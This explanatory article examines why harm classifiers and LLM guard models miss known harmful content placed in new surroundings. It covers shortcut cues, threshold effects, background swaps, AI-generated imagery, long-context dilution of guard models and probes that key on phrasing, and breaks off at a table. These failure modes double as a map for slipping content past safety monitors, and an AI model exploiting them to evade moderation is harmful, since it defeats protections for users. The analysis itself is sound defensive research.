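# Why content classifiers miss known harmful content in unfamiliar surroundings

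## What a content classifier does and what counts as a miss

A content classifier is a trained model that scores a text, an image or a video for harm and flags it when the score passes a set level. Social networks and file hosts run classifiers on uploads, and chatbot companies run them on users' requests and the chatbots' replies. A classifier that flags a harmful image, sentence or request on its own may miss the same content when the surroundings change. The surroundings are everything else in the input, such as the scene behind an object, the paragraphs around a sentence, the format, the style or the earlier turns of a conversation. Researchers have measured such misses in different kinds of systems and traced them to different causes.

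### Hash matching and learned classification

Hash matching recognises copies of files already identified as harmful, so it can catch some harmful content without a classifier. A hash function turns a file into a short string of digits, its hash, and a program looks for that hash in a database of hashes of listed files. With a cryptographic hash function, changing one pixel produces an unrelated hash, so only exact copies match. A perceptual hash function gives similar hashes to similar pictures. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes a simplified example. The function converts a picture to greyscale, shrinks it, and divides it into a five-by-five grid. It then writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one, and the 25 digits form the hash. Two pictures match when the distance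 between their hashes is no greater than a chosen limit.

The hash describes the picture as a whole, and no step in the procedure identifies the objects in it. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, but two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may.

Platforms therefore add learned classifiers to find what no list contains. Google's *What is CSAM?* explains how the company uses both methods for child sexual abuse material. Hash matching finds known images, and classifiers look for images that nobody has seen before. Specialist reviewers confirm the new finds, which then go into the hash database. Google's *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* (2022) states that about 90% of reported imagery matched already identified material. That figure leaves out images that are on no list and that the classifier also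 misses, so it gives little idea of how much new material there is.

The regulator Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026), a statement of 16 November, also recommends that certain services use hash matching and, as a separate measure, technology that can detect abuse images not previously identified. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that the duty to look for unseen material falls on large platforms, covers only what users share publicly, and would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves. Learned classifiers thus ordinarily work on unfamiliar pictures, and missing a harmful one is a failure at the job platforms adopted them to do.

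### From labelled examples to a verdict

Developers build a classifier from a large collection of items that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. A training program runs each item through the model, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the model's numerical parameters to reduce the error, repeating this many times. The developers keep some labelled items out of training and use them afterwards to test the model. The labels show which items are harmful but not which part of an item makes it harmful, so the model can use any feature that helps predict the label.

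The finished model gives each item a score, often between 0 and 1. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system flags items that score above it and passes those that score below.

Two of the four kinds of classifier that matter for the experiments on unfamiliar surroundings are image classifiers and guard models. An image classifier computes a score from a picture's pixels. A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether a prompt or a reply is safe. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) treats it as a function that labels each text safe or unsafe. The label depends on the model's raw score for the answer "unsafe" minus its raw score for "safe", with zero as the cut-off.

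A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a larger model. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method in *False Sense of Security*. Researchers run many prompts, each labeled malicious or benign, through a language model and record the list of numbers that its last layer holds at the last token (the last word or fragment of a word). They then fit a simple classifier that separates the two groups of lists. This doesn't change the language model, and because the model computes those activations anyway, running a probe takes very little extra computation.

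The last kind is a general language model with written instructions and no special training for the task. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used one to sort chatbot replies into six categories, such as compliance, refusal and a request for clarification. Llama-3.1-8B judged each reply three times under differently worded versions of the same rubric, and disagreements went to a panel of several judges. A prompted model often returns only a verdict. It still has something like a threshold, but the threshold is implicit in the wording of the instructions, so nobody can read it directly.

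Even an explicit score may be less informative than it looks. If a score is to serve as a probability, about 80% of the items scored 0.8 should be harmful. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) notes that a guard model can rank harmful items above harmless ones very well and still fail this test, as two strong models, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, do. Scores that bunch at the ends of the scale are a harder practical problem. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard for images and text that gives its verdict directly with one that writes out its reasoning first. In the reasoning guard, 99.8% of scores were at zero or one, which left the operator almost no room to choose a threshold. When false alarms were limited to at most 1% of harmless items, that guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

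### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A miss is a harmful item that the classifier passes, and a false alarm is a harmless item that it flags. Ofcom uses the statistical terms "false negative rate" for the miss rate and "false positive rate" for the false alarm rate. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, so recall and the miss rate add up to 100%.

New surroundings can affect one kind of error without affecting the other, as an invented example shows. A classifier scores ten harmful and ten harmless items, with a threshold of 0.5. Placing the harmful items in new surroundings then lowers each of their scores by 0.25.

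| Items | Scores | Flagged at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, usual surroundings | 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.82, 0.77, 0.71, 0.66, 0.62, 0.57, 0.41 | 9 of 10 |
| Harmful, new surroundings | 0.70, 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.52, 0.46, 0.41, 0.37, 0.32, 0.16 | 5 of 10 |
| Harmless | 0.56, 0.44, 0.40, 0.36, 0.33, 0.24, 0.18, 0.13, 0.09, 0.04 | 1 of 10 |

If recall drops from 90% to 50% while the false alarm rate stays at 10%, an operator who watches only complaints about wrongly blocked posts will not notice. A common way of setting the threshold does not help either. The operator scores a sample of harmless items and sets the threshold so that only a small share q of them exceeds it. For a sample of m independent items, *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the false alarm rate on further harmless items of the same sort is at most q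 + √(ln(2/δ) / 2m). With 10,000 items, q at 1% and δ at 5%, this bound is about 2.4%. The calculation uses no harmful items, and the paper notes that controlling false alarms does not limit the miss rate.

If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.3, the classifier in the example again flags nine of the ten harmful items, but it also flags five of the ten harmless ones. The new surroundings have brought the two groups of scores closer together, so no threshold can separate them as well as before. If the surroundings had lowered the harmless scores by 0.25 as well (stopping at zero), recall at 0.5 would still be 50%, but a threshold of 0.25 would restore the original result of nine hits and one false alarm.

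Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists took over for the study of perception, has names and measures for this difference. Sensitivity is how well an observer tells harmful from harmless. Criterion is how much evidence the observer requires before answering "harmful". With H for the share of harmful items flagged and F for the share of harmless items flagged, the standard formulas are

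d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where d′ measures sensitivity, c measures the criterion, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. The formulas assume that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. A positive c means a reluctance to answer "harmful", a negative c a readiness to do so.

In the table, d′ is 2.56 for the usual surroundings and 1.28 for the new ones. It stays at 1.28 when the threshold is lowered to 0.3, because moving the threshold does not change sensitivity. A classifier can also become more conservative, as measured by the criterion c, without anyone adjusting it. Here c rises from 0 to 0.64 with the threshold still at 0.5, because c is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two groups, and that midpoint has moved.

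The same arithmetic works for people. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, occupied volunteers with a visual task and then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. In one experiment, 71% of those shown an unexpected object answered yes, as did about 7% of those shown none. The formulas give a criterion of 0.45. As a group, these observers leaned towards answering "no", so some of their failures to report the object reflect that caution rather than a failure to see it.

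Gupta and Tanwisuth applied the formulas to language models, counting a refusal as a flag. They gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under eight families of system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. Average sensitivity (d′) changed little, from 2.25 under prompts that put evidence first to 2.46 under prompts that put answering first. The criterion changed more, averaging 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusal and 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering, and it was lower under the refusal prompts in all 13 models. Three commercial models received only about 30 requests each, so their individual figures are rough. If the same holds for language models prompted to act as classifiers, rewriting their instructions would mostly move the threshold and do little to restore sensitivity where the surroundings have reduced it.

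In real systems, d′ and c can change at the same time. Chen and colleagues placed harmful samples in harmless text and increased the total length from about 250 words to about 32,000. Over 15 guard configurations, recall fell by 50 percentage points on average, while the share of harmless texts that the guards correctly passed fell by 1.3 points. For one configuration, LlamaGuard3-8B, recall fell from 66.1% to 14.5% and the false alarm rate from 7.9% to 1.8%. By the formulas above, d′ fell from 1.83 to 1.05 and c rose from 0.50 to 1.58. A lower threshold for long texts would therefore recover some of the lost recall, but the false alarm rate would be higher than on short texts at the same recall.

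A threshold can also go wrong when only the format of the task changes. *UniGuard* (2026) finds that an uncalibrated guard's confidence scores vary between input formats, so a threshold tuned on one format may not work the same way on another. Additional training aimed at the confidence scores made thresholds carry over better.

### Three things that can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in a classifier's training data and the inputs it receives in use. The term covers several situations that call for different remedies. Dividing each input into content and surroundings helps to distinguish these situations. The content is the part that makes the input harmful, if anything does, and the surroundings are the rest.

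A death threat is as much a threat after two paragraphs about football as it is on a line by itself. Suppose the training data contained plenty of threats, but none in the middle of football reports. A threat in a football report is then familiar content with the same correct label, and only its surroundings are new. In probability notation, with h for content and s for surroundings, P(s | h) differs between training and use, while the correct label for h does not. This is known harm in new surroundings, and a miss here is puzzling because the training data contained what the classifier needed to recognize the threat.

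A classifier may also miss a fraud scheme that criminals devise after it is trained, because its training data had no relevant examples. This is a different kind of miss because the content itself is new, so better handling of surroundings would not help.

Surroundings can also change the correct label. The threat is evidence when a court report quotes it, and two posts that are harmless separately can be harmful together. A classifier trained to look at the content alone would get such cases wrong, which rules out the most obvious fix for misses in new surroundings.

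Ofcom uses "known" for particular files that are already on a list. Here "known" also covers images and sentences that nobody has seen before, as long as the training data covered that kind of harmful content.

Experiments do not always separate new harm from known harm in new words. Wang and colleagues trained probes on one collection of malicious prompts and tested them on others. The probes were right on more than 98% of held-out prompts from the training collections, but on between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from two unfamiliar collections, depending on the language model and the training set. Collections made by different people may differ in topic as well as phrasing, so the drop could come from new harm, known harm in new words, or both. Further experiments, which varied the harmful meaning and the phrasing separately, showed that the probes depended heavily on phrasing.

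### Shortcut cues

Phrasing of that sort is a shortcut cue, meaning a feature that accompanied harmful content in the training data but is not what makes the content harmful. The general idea comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test items resembling the training data and fails on items that differ systematically from that data.

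The simplest example in "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small neural network learned to tell them apart and did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers put the shapes in other positions, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, because it had learned to classify them by position. A person would go by shape, as the researchers intended, but rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels all fit the training pictures equally well.

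Geirhos and colleagues describe cases with higher stakes. Image recognisers that identify cows on grass fail on cows at the beach, and one labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. Large datasets do not solve this problem, because cows usually stand on grass in those too.

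Geirhos and colleagues argue that networks learn shortcuts partly because shortcuts are easy to learn, and the most common training objective does little to make a network find other features once a simple one separates the classes. A short calculation suggests that even a perfect learner would rely on shortcuts, so ease of learning is not necessary for the problem to occur.

Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless items and the classifier can detect two cues. The content cue, such as a threatening phrase, occurs in 90% of harmful items and 10% of harmless ones. The surroundings cue, such as the layout of the forum most of the harmful examples came from, occurs in 95% of harmful items and 5% of harmless ones. Suppose also that the cues are independent within each group, so the phrase is equally common in harmful items with and without the forum layout, and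 the same is true of harmless items.

Since the two groups are equal in size, the odds of harm start at 1 to 1, and each cue multiplies them. The content cue is nine times as common in harmful items, so its presence multiplies the odds by 9 and its absence divides them by 9. For the surroundings cue the factor is 19. With 10,000 items in each group the four combinations look like this:

| Cues present | Harmful items | Harmless items | Odds of harm | Probability of harm | Verdict at 0.5 |
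|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content and surroundings | 8,550 | 50 | 171 to 1 | 0.99 | Flag |
| Content only | 450 | 950 | 9 to 19 | 0.32 | Pass |
| Surroundings only | 950 | 450 | 19 to 9 | 0.68 | Flag |
| Neither | 50 | 8,550 | 1 to 171 | 0.01 | Pass |

When the threatening phrase appears in its usual surroundings, the classifier's estimated odds of harm are 9 × 19 = 171 to 1, a probability of about 0.99. When the same phrase appears without those surroundings, the odds fall to 9/19, a probability of about 0.32. At a threshold of 0.5, the item is a miss.

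This verdict is the correct policy for the training data. Of the 1,400 items with the phrase but without the forum layout, 950 are harmless. Flagging them all would catch 450 more harmful items but add 950 false alarms, raising total errors from 1,000 to 1,500. No rule based on these two cues makes fewer errors than the one in the table, yet its verdict follows the surroundings cue in every row. The phrase changes the score, but never enough to cross the threshold. This happens whenever the surroundings are the more reliable cue, as they are here by 19 to 9.

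If harmful items appear in many different places once the classifier is in use, so that only 5% of them have the forum layout, the same share as among harmless items, the classifier flags 500 of 10,000 harmful items, down from 9,500. Recall falls from 95% to 5%, while the false alarm rate stays at 5%. The classifier misses 9,500 harmful items, including 8,550 that contain the threatening phrase, even though it detects the phrase and counts it as evidence of harm.

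The phrase still raises the score, since an item with the phrase alone gets 0.32 and an item with neither cue gets 0.01. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would bring recall back to 90.5%, but it would nearly triple the false alarm rate, to 14.5%. The equal group sizes are unrealistic, but they do not cause the effect. If only one item in a hundred were harmful, the odds of harm with both cues present would be 171 to 99, enough for a flag. Every other combination would pass, so the classifier would still flag the phrase only in its usual surroundings.

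An ordinary held-out test cannot reveal any of this in advance, because its items come from the same collection as the training data and keep the same pairing. On those items, the rule in the table is right 95% of the time, while a rule that used only the threatening phrase would be right 90% of the time. A developer who compared these results would therefore choose the rule in the table, even though it relies on a shortcut.

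## Known objects and known harmful images in new scenes

A test can expose a shortcut if its items come from places missing from the training data. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona built such a test from photographs of wild animals. The pictures are harmless, but the study shows the problem clearly because it tested the same species in new places.

### The same animals at new locations

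The photographs came from camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild to monitor animals. These fixed cameras take pictures when they detect heat or movement, so no photographer picks the subject or the framing, and all the pictures from one camera have nearly the same background. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest. Each picture was labeled either as empty or as one of 15 kinds of animal, such as coyote, bobcat or bird. The researchers kept to one region so that the same species would appear across the locations.

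The researchers trained the classifier on pictures taken on even-numbered days at ten locations. They tested it on pictures from odd-numbered days at the same locations, which kept season and vegetation about the same in both sets, and on pictures from nine new locations. They used one more location to choose which version of the model to keep. The classifier was Inception-v3, an image network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

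The error rates in the table are the share of cases, excluding empty pictures, in which the network's top prediction for the animal was wrong. A camera trap often takes several pictures in a row, and for the sequence figures the researchers used the network's most confident prediction from the whole series.

| What the network classified | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
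| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Whole pictures in sequence | 17.70% | 34.53% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |
| Cropped pictures in sequence | 7.06% | 15.77% |

On whole pictures, the network was wrong about twice as often at new locations as at familiar ones. Training and testing it on pictures cropped to a box around the animal removed most of the scenery and cut both error rates by more than half. The gap between them shrank from 22 percentage points to 11, but errors were still more than twice as common at new locations, so cropping did not reduce the relative effect of a change of place.

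Beery and colleagues found a similar overall mix of species in the two tests, so difficult animals at the new locations probably do not explain the gap. A shortage of pictures does not seem to explain it either. Accuracy at new locations was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4% when the researchers trained on a quarter, half and all of the cropped pictures from each training location. Going from two training locations to ten made little difference, although they expected the gap to narrow with many more than ten. They estimated that the network needed about 500 examples of a species to reach a given error rate at familiar locations and 10,000 at new ones, but the lines behind this estimate fit the data loosely.

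Finding an animal was much less of a problem than naming it. The researchers trained detectors, networks that draw a box around any animal in the picture, and scored them by average precision, which rewards correct boxes and penalises false ones. The score fell from about 77% at familiar locations to about 71% at new ones. When the researchers used only the best answer from each sequence, it was about 85% at both. A moderation system that first locates people or objects and then classifies them might therefore make most of its additional errors in new scenes during classification.

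However, the locations differed in more than their backgrounds. The cameras were of different types, some used infrared light and others a white flash, and they stood at different angles and distances. The study measures the combined effect of these differences, so isolating the effect of the background requires a different kind of experiment.

### Swapping the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) changed the backgrounds of photographs but kept the objects the same. They sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, fish and vehicle, then cut out the object and pasted it onto the background of another picture. In one version, the new background came from a picture of the same class, so a fish might appear in another fish's water. In another, it came from a class picked at random.

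The first version serves as a control, because cutting and pasting leaves traces that can themselves confuse a network. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, was right on 96.2% of the original pictures, 82.3% of those with a new background of the same class, and 76.3% of those with a random background. Accuracy fell by about 20 points from the originals to the random backgrounds, but only the six-point drop between the two edited versions measures what the network lost when the background stopped matching the object. The other 14 points or so reflect the editing and the loss of the original setting.

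This last loss ranged from 6 to 14 points for five networks trained on ImageNet, and from 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues considered whether the number of training pictures or ImageNet's finer classes explained the difference, but a preliminary check supported neither explanation.

Networks trained only on backgrounds named the right class about 40–50% of the time, when guessing would give 11%. The background is thus a useful cue, like the forum layout in the earlier two-cue example. Networks trained on ordinary pictures needed the background to classify about 35% of test images correctly.

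Training on random backgrounds largely removed the network's dependence on background. A network trained this way was 17.3 points more accurate than one trained on ordinary pictures when tested on random backgrounds, and 22.3 points more accurate when the backgrounds always came from one particular wrong class. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across five tests that used the same objects in different settings. It did worse than the ordinary network on unedited pictures, as one would expect, because background is usually a helpful cue. Operators who train classifiers this way accept more errors on typical images to reduce errors on unusual ones.

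More accurate networks tended to lose less accuracy when the background changed, but *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) suggests that progress has not eliminated the problem. It finds that object recognition declines steadily as semantic distance grows, meaning as the object becomes less related to its scene. As a control, the study also placed the cut-out objects on plain black, plain white or random noise whose coarse patterns are stronger than its fine ones. If a network recognises an object on a neutral background but not in an unlikely scene, the object itself is not the cause of the failure.

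Wildlife researchers are also still working on the problem. *WildIng* (2026) presents a recogniser meant to cope with changes of region, and tests it on the desert and woodland photographs of 2018 together with pictures from the African savanna. This test is harder than the original, but it is less clear evidence about known content in new scenes, because the animals change along with the scenery. If the recogniser missed a species that was absent from training, it would be missing new content.

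### Harmful photographs and AI-generated pictures

For harmful images, researchers have mostly compared whole collections instead of swapping backgrounds. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers on photographs and on AI-generated pictures of the same kinds of harm. In this comparison, the surroundings differ mainly in style, texture and layout.

The researchers searched two public sources with terms for 11 categories of harm, including hate, violence, self-harm, sexual content and deception. The photographs came from LAION-5B, a very large collection of images from the web, and the generated pictures came from Lexica, a gallery of images that people made with programs such as Stable Diffusion. Three of the researchers labelled the results. After they removed unclear cases, 10,146 images remained, about half from each source.

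Five of the eight classifiers tested were conventional ones, small models built for the task, and most of these cover only a few categories. The other three, LLaVA, InstructBLIP and GPT-4V, are general models that take both images and text. They received written instructions to judge whether an image was safe.

Qu and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so the score is high only when both are high. The table gives the results for sexual and violent images, with a dash where a classifier does not cover the category.

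| Classifier | Sexual, photographs | Sexual, generated | Violent, photographs | Violent, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD_Filter | 0.833 | 0.727 | – | – |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 | – | – |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 | – | – |
| Q16 | – | – | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.774 | 0.712 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 | 0.606 | 0.629 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.413 | 0.632 |
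| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 | 0.247 | 0.533 |

On sexual images, SD_Filter and NSFW_Detector lost the most on generated pictures, about 0.11 each. NudeNet lost 0.05, and GPT-4V and InstructBLIP lost 0.04 each. On violent images, Q16 lost 0.08 and GPT-4V lost 0.06. MultiHeaded did much better on generated pictures, and it is the only conventional classifier whose developers trained it only on generated pictures. This is good evidence that the match between training and test images matters, and that generated pictures are not simply harder. However, LLaVA also did better on generated pictures, and its training doesn't readily explain why.

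F1 is a flawed measure for comparisons of this kind because it depends on the share of test images that are harmful. In this test, 36% of the photographs and 44% of the generated pictures were harmful. With those shares, a classifier with 80% recall and a 10% false alarm rate would have an F1 of 0.81 on the photographs and 0.83 on the generated pictures. The overall mix would therefore have slightly raised the scores on generated pictures, so it does not explain the losses. The mix may have been different within a single category.

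Scores in other categories changed more, some falling and others rising. On hateful images, Q16's score fell from 0.641 on photographs to 0.336 on generated pictures, and GPT-4V's fell from 0.556 to 0.254. On political images, GPT-4V's score rose from 0.605 to 0.909.

For hate, Qu and colleagues also report the two kinds of error separately, for photographs and generated pictures combined. Q16 missed 30.6% of hateful images and falsely flagged 16.6% of harmless ones, while GPT-4V missed 14.4% and falsely flagged 42.5%. In signal detection terms, their sensitivities are fairly close, with a d′ of about 1.5 for Q16 and 1.3 for GPT-4V. They differ more in criterion (0.23 for Q16 and −0.44 for GPT-4V), so GPT-4V's lower miss rate comes from a lower threshold for flagging images.

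To find out what made some generated pictures difficult, the researchers grouped the classifiers' errors by visual similarity. Two features stood out, an artistic style and a layout of several small pictures in one frame. They then took photographs that three classifiers trained on real images had judged correctly, and made versions with each feature at different strengths. After they checked that the content had not changed, 17 photographs and 153 versions remained. The share of correct verdicts generally fell as either feature became stronger. Every photograph had started with a correct verdict, so any change could only lower the score. The larger drop with stronger changes is therefore better evidence of the features' effect than the drop alone.

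Qu and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training LLaVA further on 80% of their labelled images, including both photographs and generated pictures. They then compared it with existing classifiers on six collections. On generated pictures overall, its F1 was 0.790, against 0.600 for Q16 and NudeNet combined and 0.665 for GPT-4V. On photographs it scored 0.850, about the same as the other two (0.840 and 0.836), so it did better on generated pictures without doing worse on photographs.

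However, much of the improvement was on images from the same sources as the new training data. On the held-out part of the researchers' own collection, the retrained model scored 0.844 and the combination of Q16 and NudeNet scored 0.585. On a collection of generated pictures from elsewhere, the scores were 0.675 and 0.611. Training on generated pictures still helped with those from a different source, but the advantage fell from 0.26 to 0.06.

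Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, found that classifiers including GPT-4o and Gemini missed 4.1% to 36% of nude and sexual images set in varied scenes.

### Precision and recall on generated pictures

An F1 score cannot show whether a classifier fails by missing harmful images or by flagging harmless ones. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, October 2026) reported precision and recall separately for three moderation systems: OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon's Rekognition and Google's guard model ShieldGemma. The test used 1,500 generated images, and at least four people rated each one for five kinds of harm.

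Each cell in the table gives precision, recall and AUC, in that order. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. It does not depend on the threshold, which was 0.5 for precision and recall.

| Kind of harm | OpenAI | Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 98.2%, 30.4%, 0.92 | 64.7%, 70.7%, 0.83 | 10.0%, 20.1%, 0.50 |
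| Violence | 93.4%, 68.6%, 0.94 | 93.7%, 63.4%, 0.81 | 59.3%, 37.2%, 0.79 |
| Self-harm | 93.3%, 14.9%, 0.95 | 17.5%, 64.9%, 0.71 | 9.4%, 58.5%, 0.68 |
| Hate speech | 3.5%, 4.3%, 0.49 | 100%, 6.8%, 0.53 | 22.4%, 56.0%, 0.64 |
| Stereotypes | 5.2%, 8.2%, 0.47 | 0%, 0%, 0.49 | 9.9%, 31.7%, 0.46 |

For sexual content, the percentages imply that about 180 of the 1,500 images were harmful. OpenAI's service flagged about 55 of them and missed about 125. It wrongly flagged roughly one of the more than 1,300 harmless images.

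These misses are largely due to a high threshold. With an AUC of 0.92, the service ranked most of the missed images above most harmless ones, so a lower threshold would catch many of them with a moderate increase in false alarms. Self-harm is a more extreme case, since the service had its best AUC there, 0.95, but flagged only 14.9% of the harmful images.

A lower threshold would not help with hateful images, because OpenAI's service ranked harmful and harmless ones no better than chance. ShieldGemma had a recall of 56%, but its precision was only 22.4%. Flagging images at random would have given a precision of about 16%, the share of all the images that were hateful.

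Neither ShieldGemma nor OpenAI's service has a category for hate speech or stereotypes in images, so the researchers used each system's highest score in any category. Low recall on hate speech and stereotypes mostly reflects these missing categories, and is weak evidence of how the systems handle known harm in new surroundings. Sexual content and violence are better tests of that.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that the systems did poorly partly because their developers had probably trained them mainly on real images. The test cannot confirm this, because it included no comparable set of harmful photographs. Some of the misses may have occurred simply because the main figures count even mildly harmful images as harmful, and a system with a high threshold would pass many mildly harmful photographs too. The comparison by Qu and colleagues is more informative about the effect of generated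 images themselves, while this test shows how the errors divide between misses and false alarms.

### Offline and online evaluation

The two tests above are offline evaluations, in which researchers run a classifier on a fixed set of labelled images. In an online evaluation, the classifier runs on the images that people upload to a service. OpenAI (2026) reports both kinds of evaluation in the model card it published on 16 November for its new classifier of child sexual abuse images.

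Possessing such images is a crime in most countries, so few organisations can assemble a test set. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, explain that OpenAI trained and evaluated the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases, with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American organisation that receives reports of this material. The legal restrictions also prevent outside researchers from repeating the background-swap experiments with this material, so only organisations with lawful access could directly measure the effect of surroundings.

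A labelled test set can be used to calculate recall, both overall and for separate groups. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the classifier's main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, against 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups reported. It therefore missed 2.5 to 4 times as large a share of the images tagged as showing Black people. The kind of harm is the same in every group, so this is a failure on known harm, although the cause can't be determined from these figures. Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the gap and call on it to investigate.

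In online evaluation, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If the existing tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 of them were abusive, the new classifier would flag 520 and still find about 100, raising precision from 10% to about 19%. That fits OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse.

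This helps the people who review flagged images, but it doesn't measure recall. Reviewers see the images a classifier flags, while hardly anyone checks the far larger number it passes. If both tools miss the same images, they will appear to find equally many. Recall from the offline test is not a reliable substitute, because images from past cases may differ from those people upload today.

Precision can also vary from one service to another. Newsroom America reports early results from outside companies that tried the classifier. Reviewers at fal, a company that hosts image-generating models, confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, which makes video software, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The two figures are not directly comparable because one counts reviewers' confirmations and the other counts bans, but neither company could have predicted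 its result from OpenAI's offline test.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the card's section on known limitations describes how the lack of common standards in the field and the difficulty of working with such sensitive data affect the classifier. They add that other developers do not publish model cards for their classifiers, so nobody can tell whether competing products do better or worse.

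### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. The company's classifier did not flag the stream. Sonderby (2019), writing for Facebook in *Update on New Zealand*, said the company removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police. Good Morning America reported that the video had about 4,000 views by then.

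Rosen, the company's vice-president for product management, gave a fuller explanation in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*. A classifier has to learn from thousands of examples, and he said Facebook's systems worked well for nudity, terrorist propaganda and graphic violence because many examples existed. There were not many examples of attacks like this one because, as Engadget's *Facebook vows to improve AI detection of terrorist videos* (2019) quotes him, "these events are thankfully rare". The classifier missed the live broadcast, and nobody who watched it reported it.

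Rosen treats the stream as a new kind of content, but it could also be known harm in new surroundings. Facebook already had a classifier for graphic violence, which the attack certainly was, but the gunman filmed it with a camera he wore, and the training data may have contained little violence from that viewpoint. Distinguishing the two explanations would require testing the classifier on other violence filmed in the same way and on similar attacks filmed by bystanders. Rosen's account is a company's explanation of a single failure and includes no such test.

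Once Facebook had the video, it could use hash matching to look for copies. In the first 24 hours it blocked at least 1.2 million copies during upload and removed about 300,000 more after people had posted them. Roughly one in five of the copies Facebook found had got past the check at upload. The true proportion may have been higher, because the count leaves out copies that nobody found. But some of the 300,000 may have been posted before Facebook had listed that version of the video, and the check could not have caught those.

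Altered versions of the New Zealand shooter's video made matching difficult. ITPro's *Facebook offers insight into how the NZ shooter video spread* (2019) reports that Facebook shared more than 800 visually distinct versions with the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, a body through which technology companies cooperate. If a copy's perceptual hash is too far from every hash on the list, the copy goes unmatched until someone finds it and adds its hash.

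Facebook first responded to the shortage of examples by looking for substitutes. In September 2019 it announced that it was getting footage from police firearms training in the United States and Britain, so that its systems could learn to recognise real violence filmed from the attacker's viewpoint without flagging films and video games. This resembles training on random backgrounds, because both add combinations of content and surroundings that ordinary data lack.

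Classifiers also no longer always need thousands of examples of each kind of harm. In tests by Qu and colleagues, GPT-4V identified violent photographs from a written definition, without training on their labelled images. Its F1 of 0.774 was better than that of either conventional classifier covering the category, but it was slow, taking about three seconds per image. GPT-4V dates from 2023, and the test used still photographs, so the results are only a rough guide to how a current model would do on a live stream.

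## Prompt detectors that learned the wording instead of the harm

Researchers can replace the background of a photograph and keep the object, but it is harder to separate a written request's harmful meaning from its phrasing, because the same words carry both. Wang and colleagues tried to separate the two in a study of probes, after finding that probes with nearly perfect test scores missed most of the harmful requests in other datasets.

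### Results on unseen collections

Their probes read the last layer of seven language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The researchers trained each probe on harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They then tested it on three collections that were not in its training data. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so accuracy on them equals recall. Dolly contains only harmless prompts, so every flag there is a false alarm. The table gives the results for the largest model in each family.

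| Language model and harmful training set | Accuracy, familiar collections | Recall, HarmBench | Recall, AdvBench | False alarms, Dolly |
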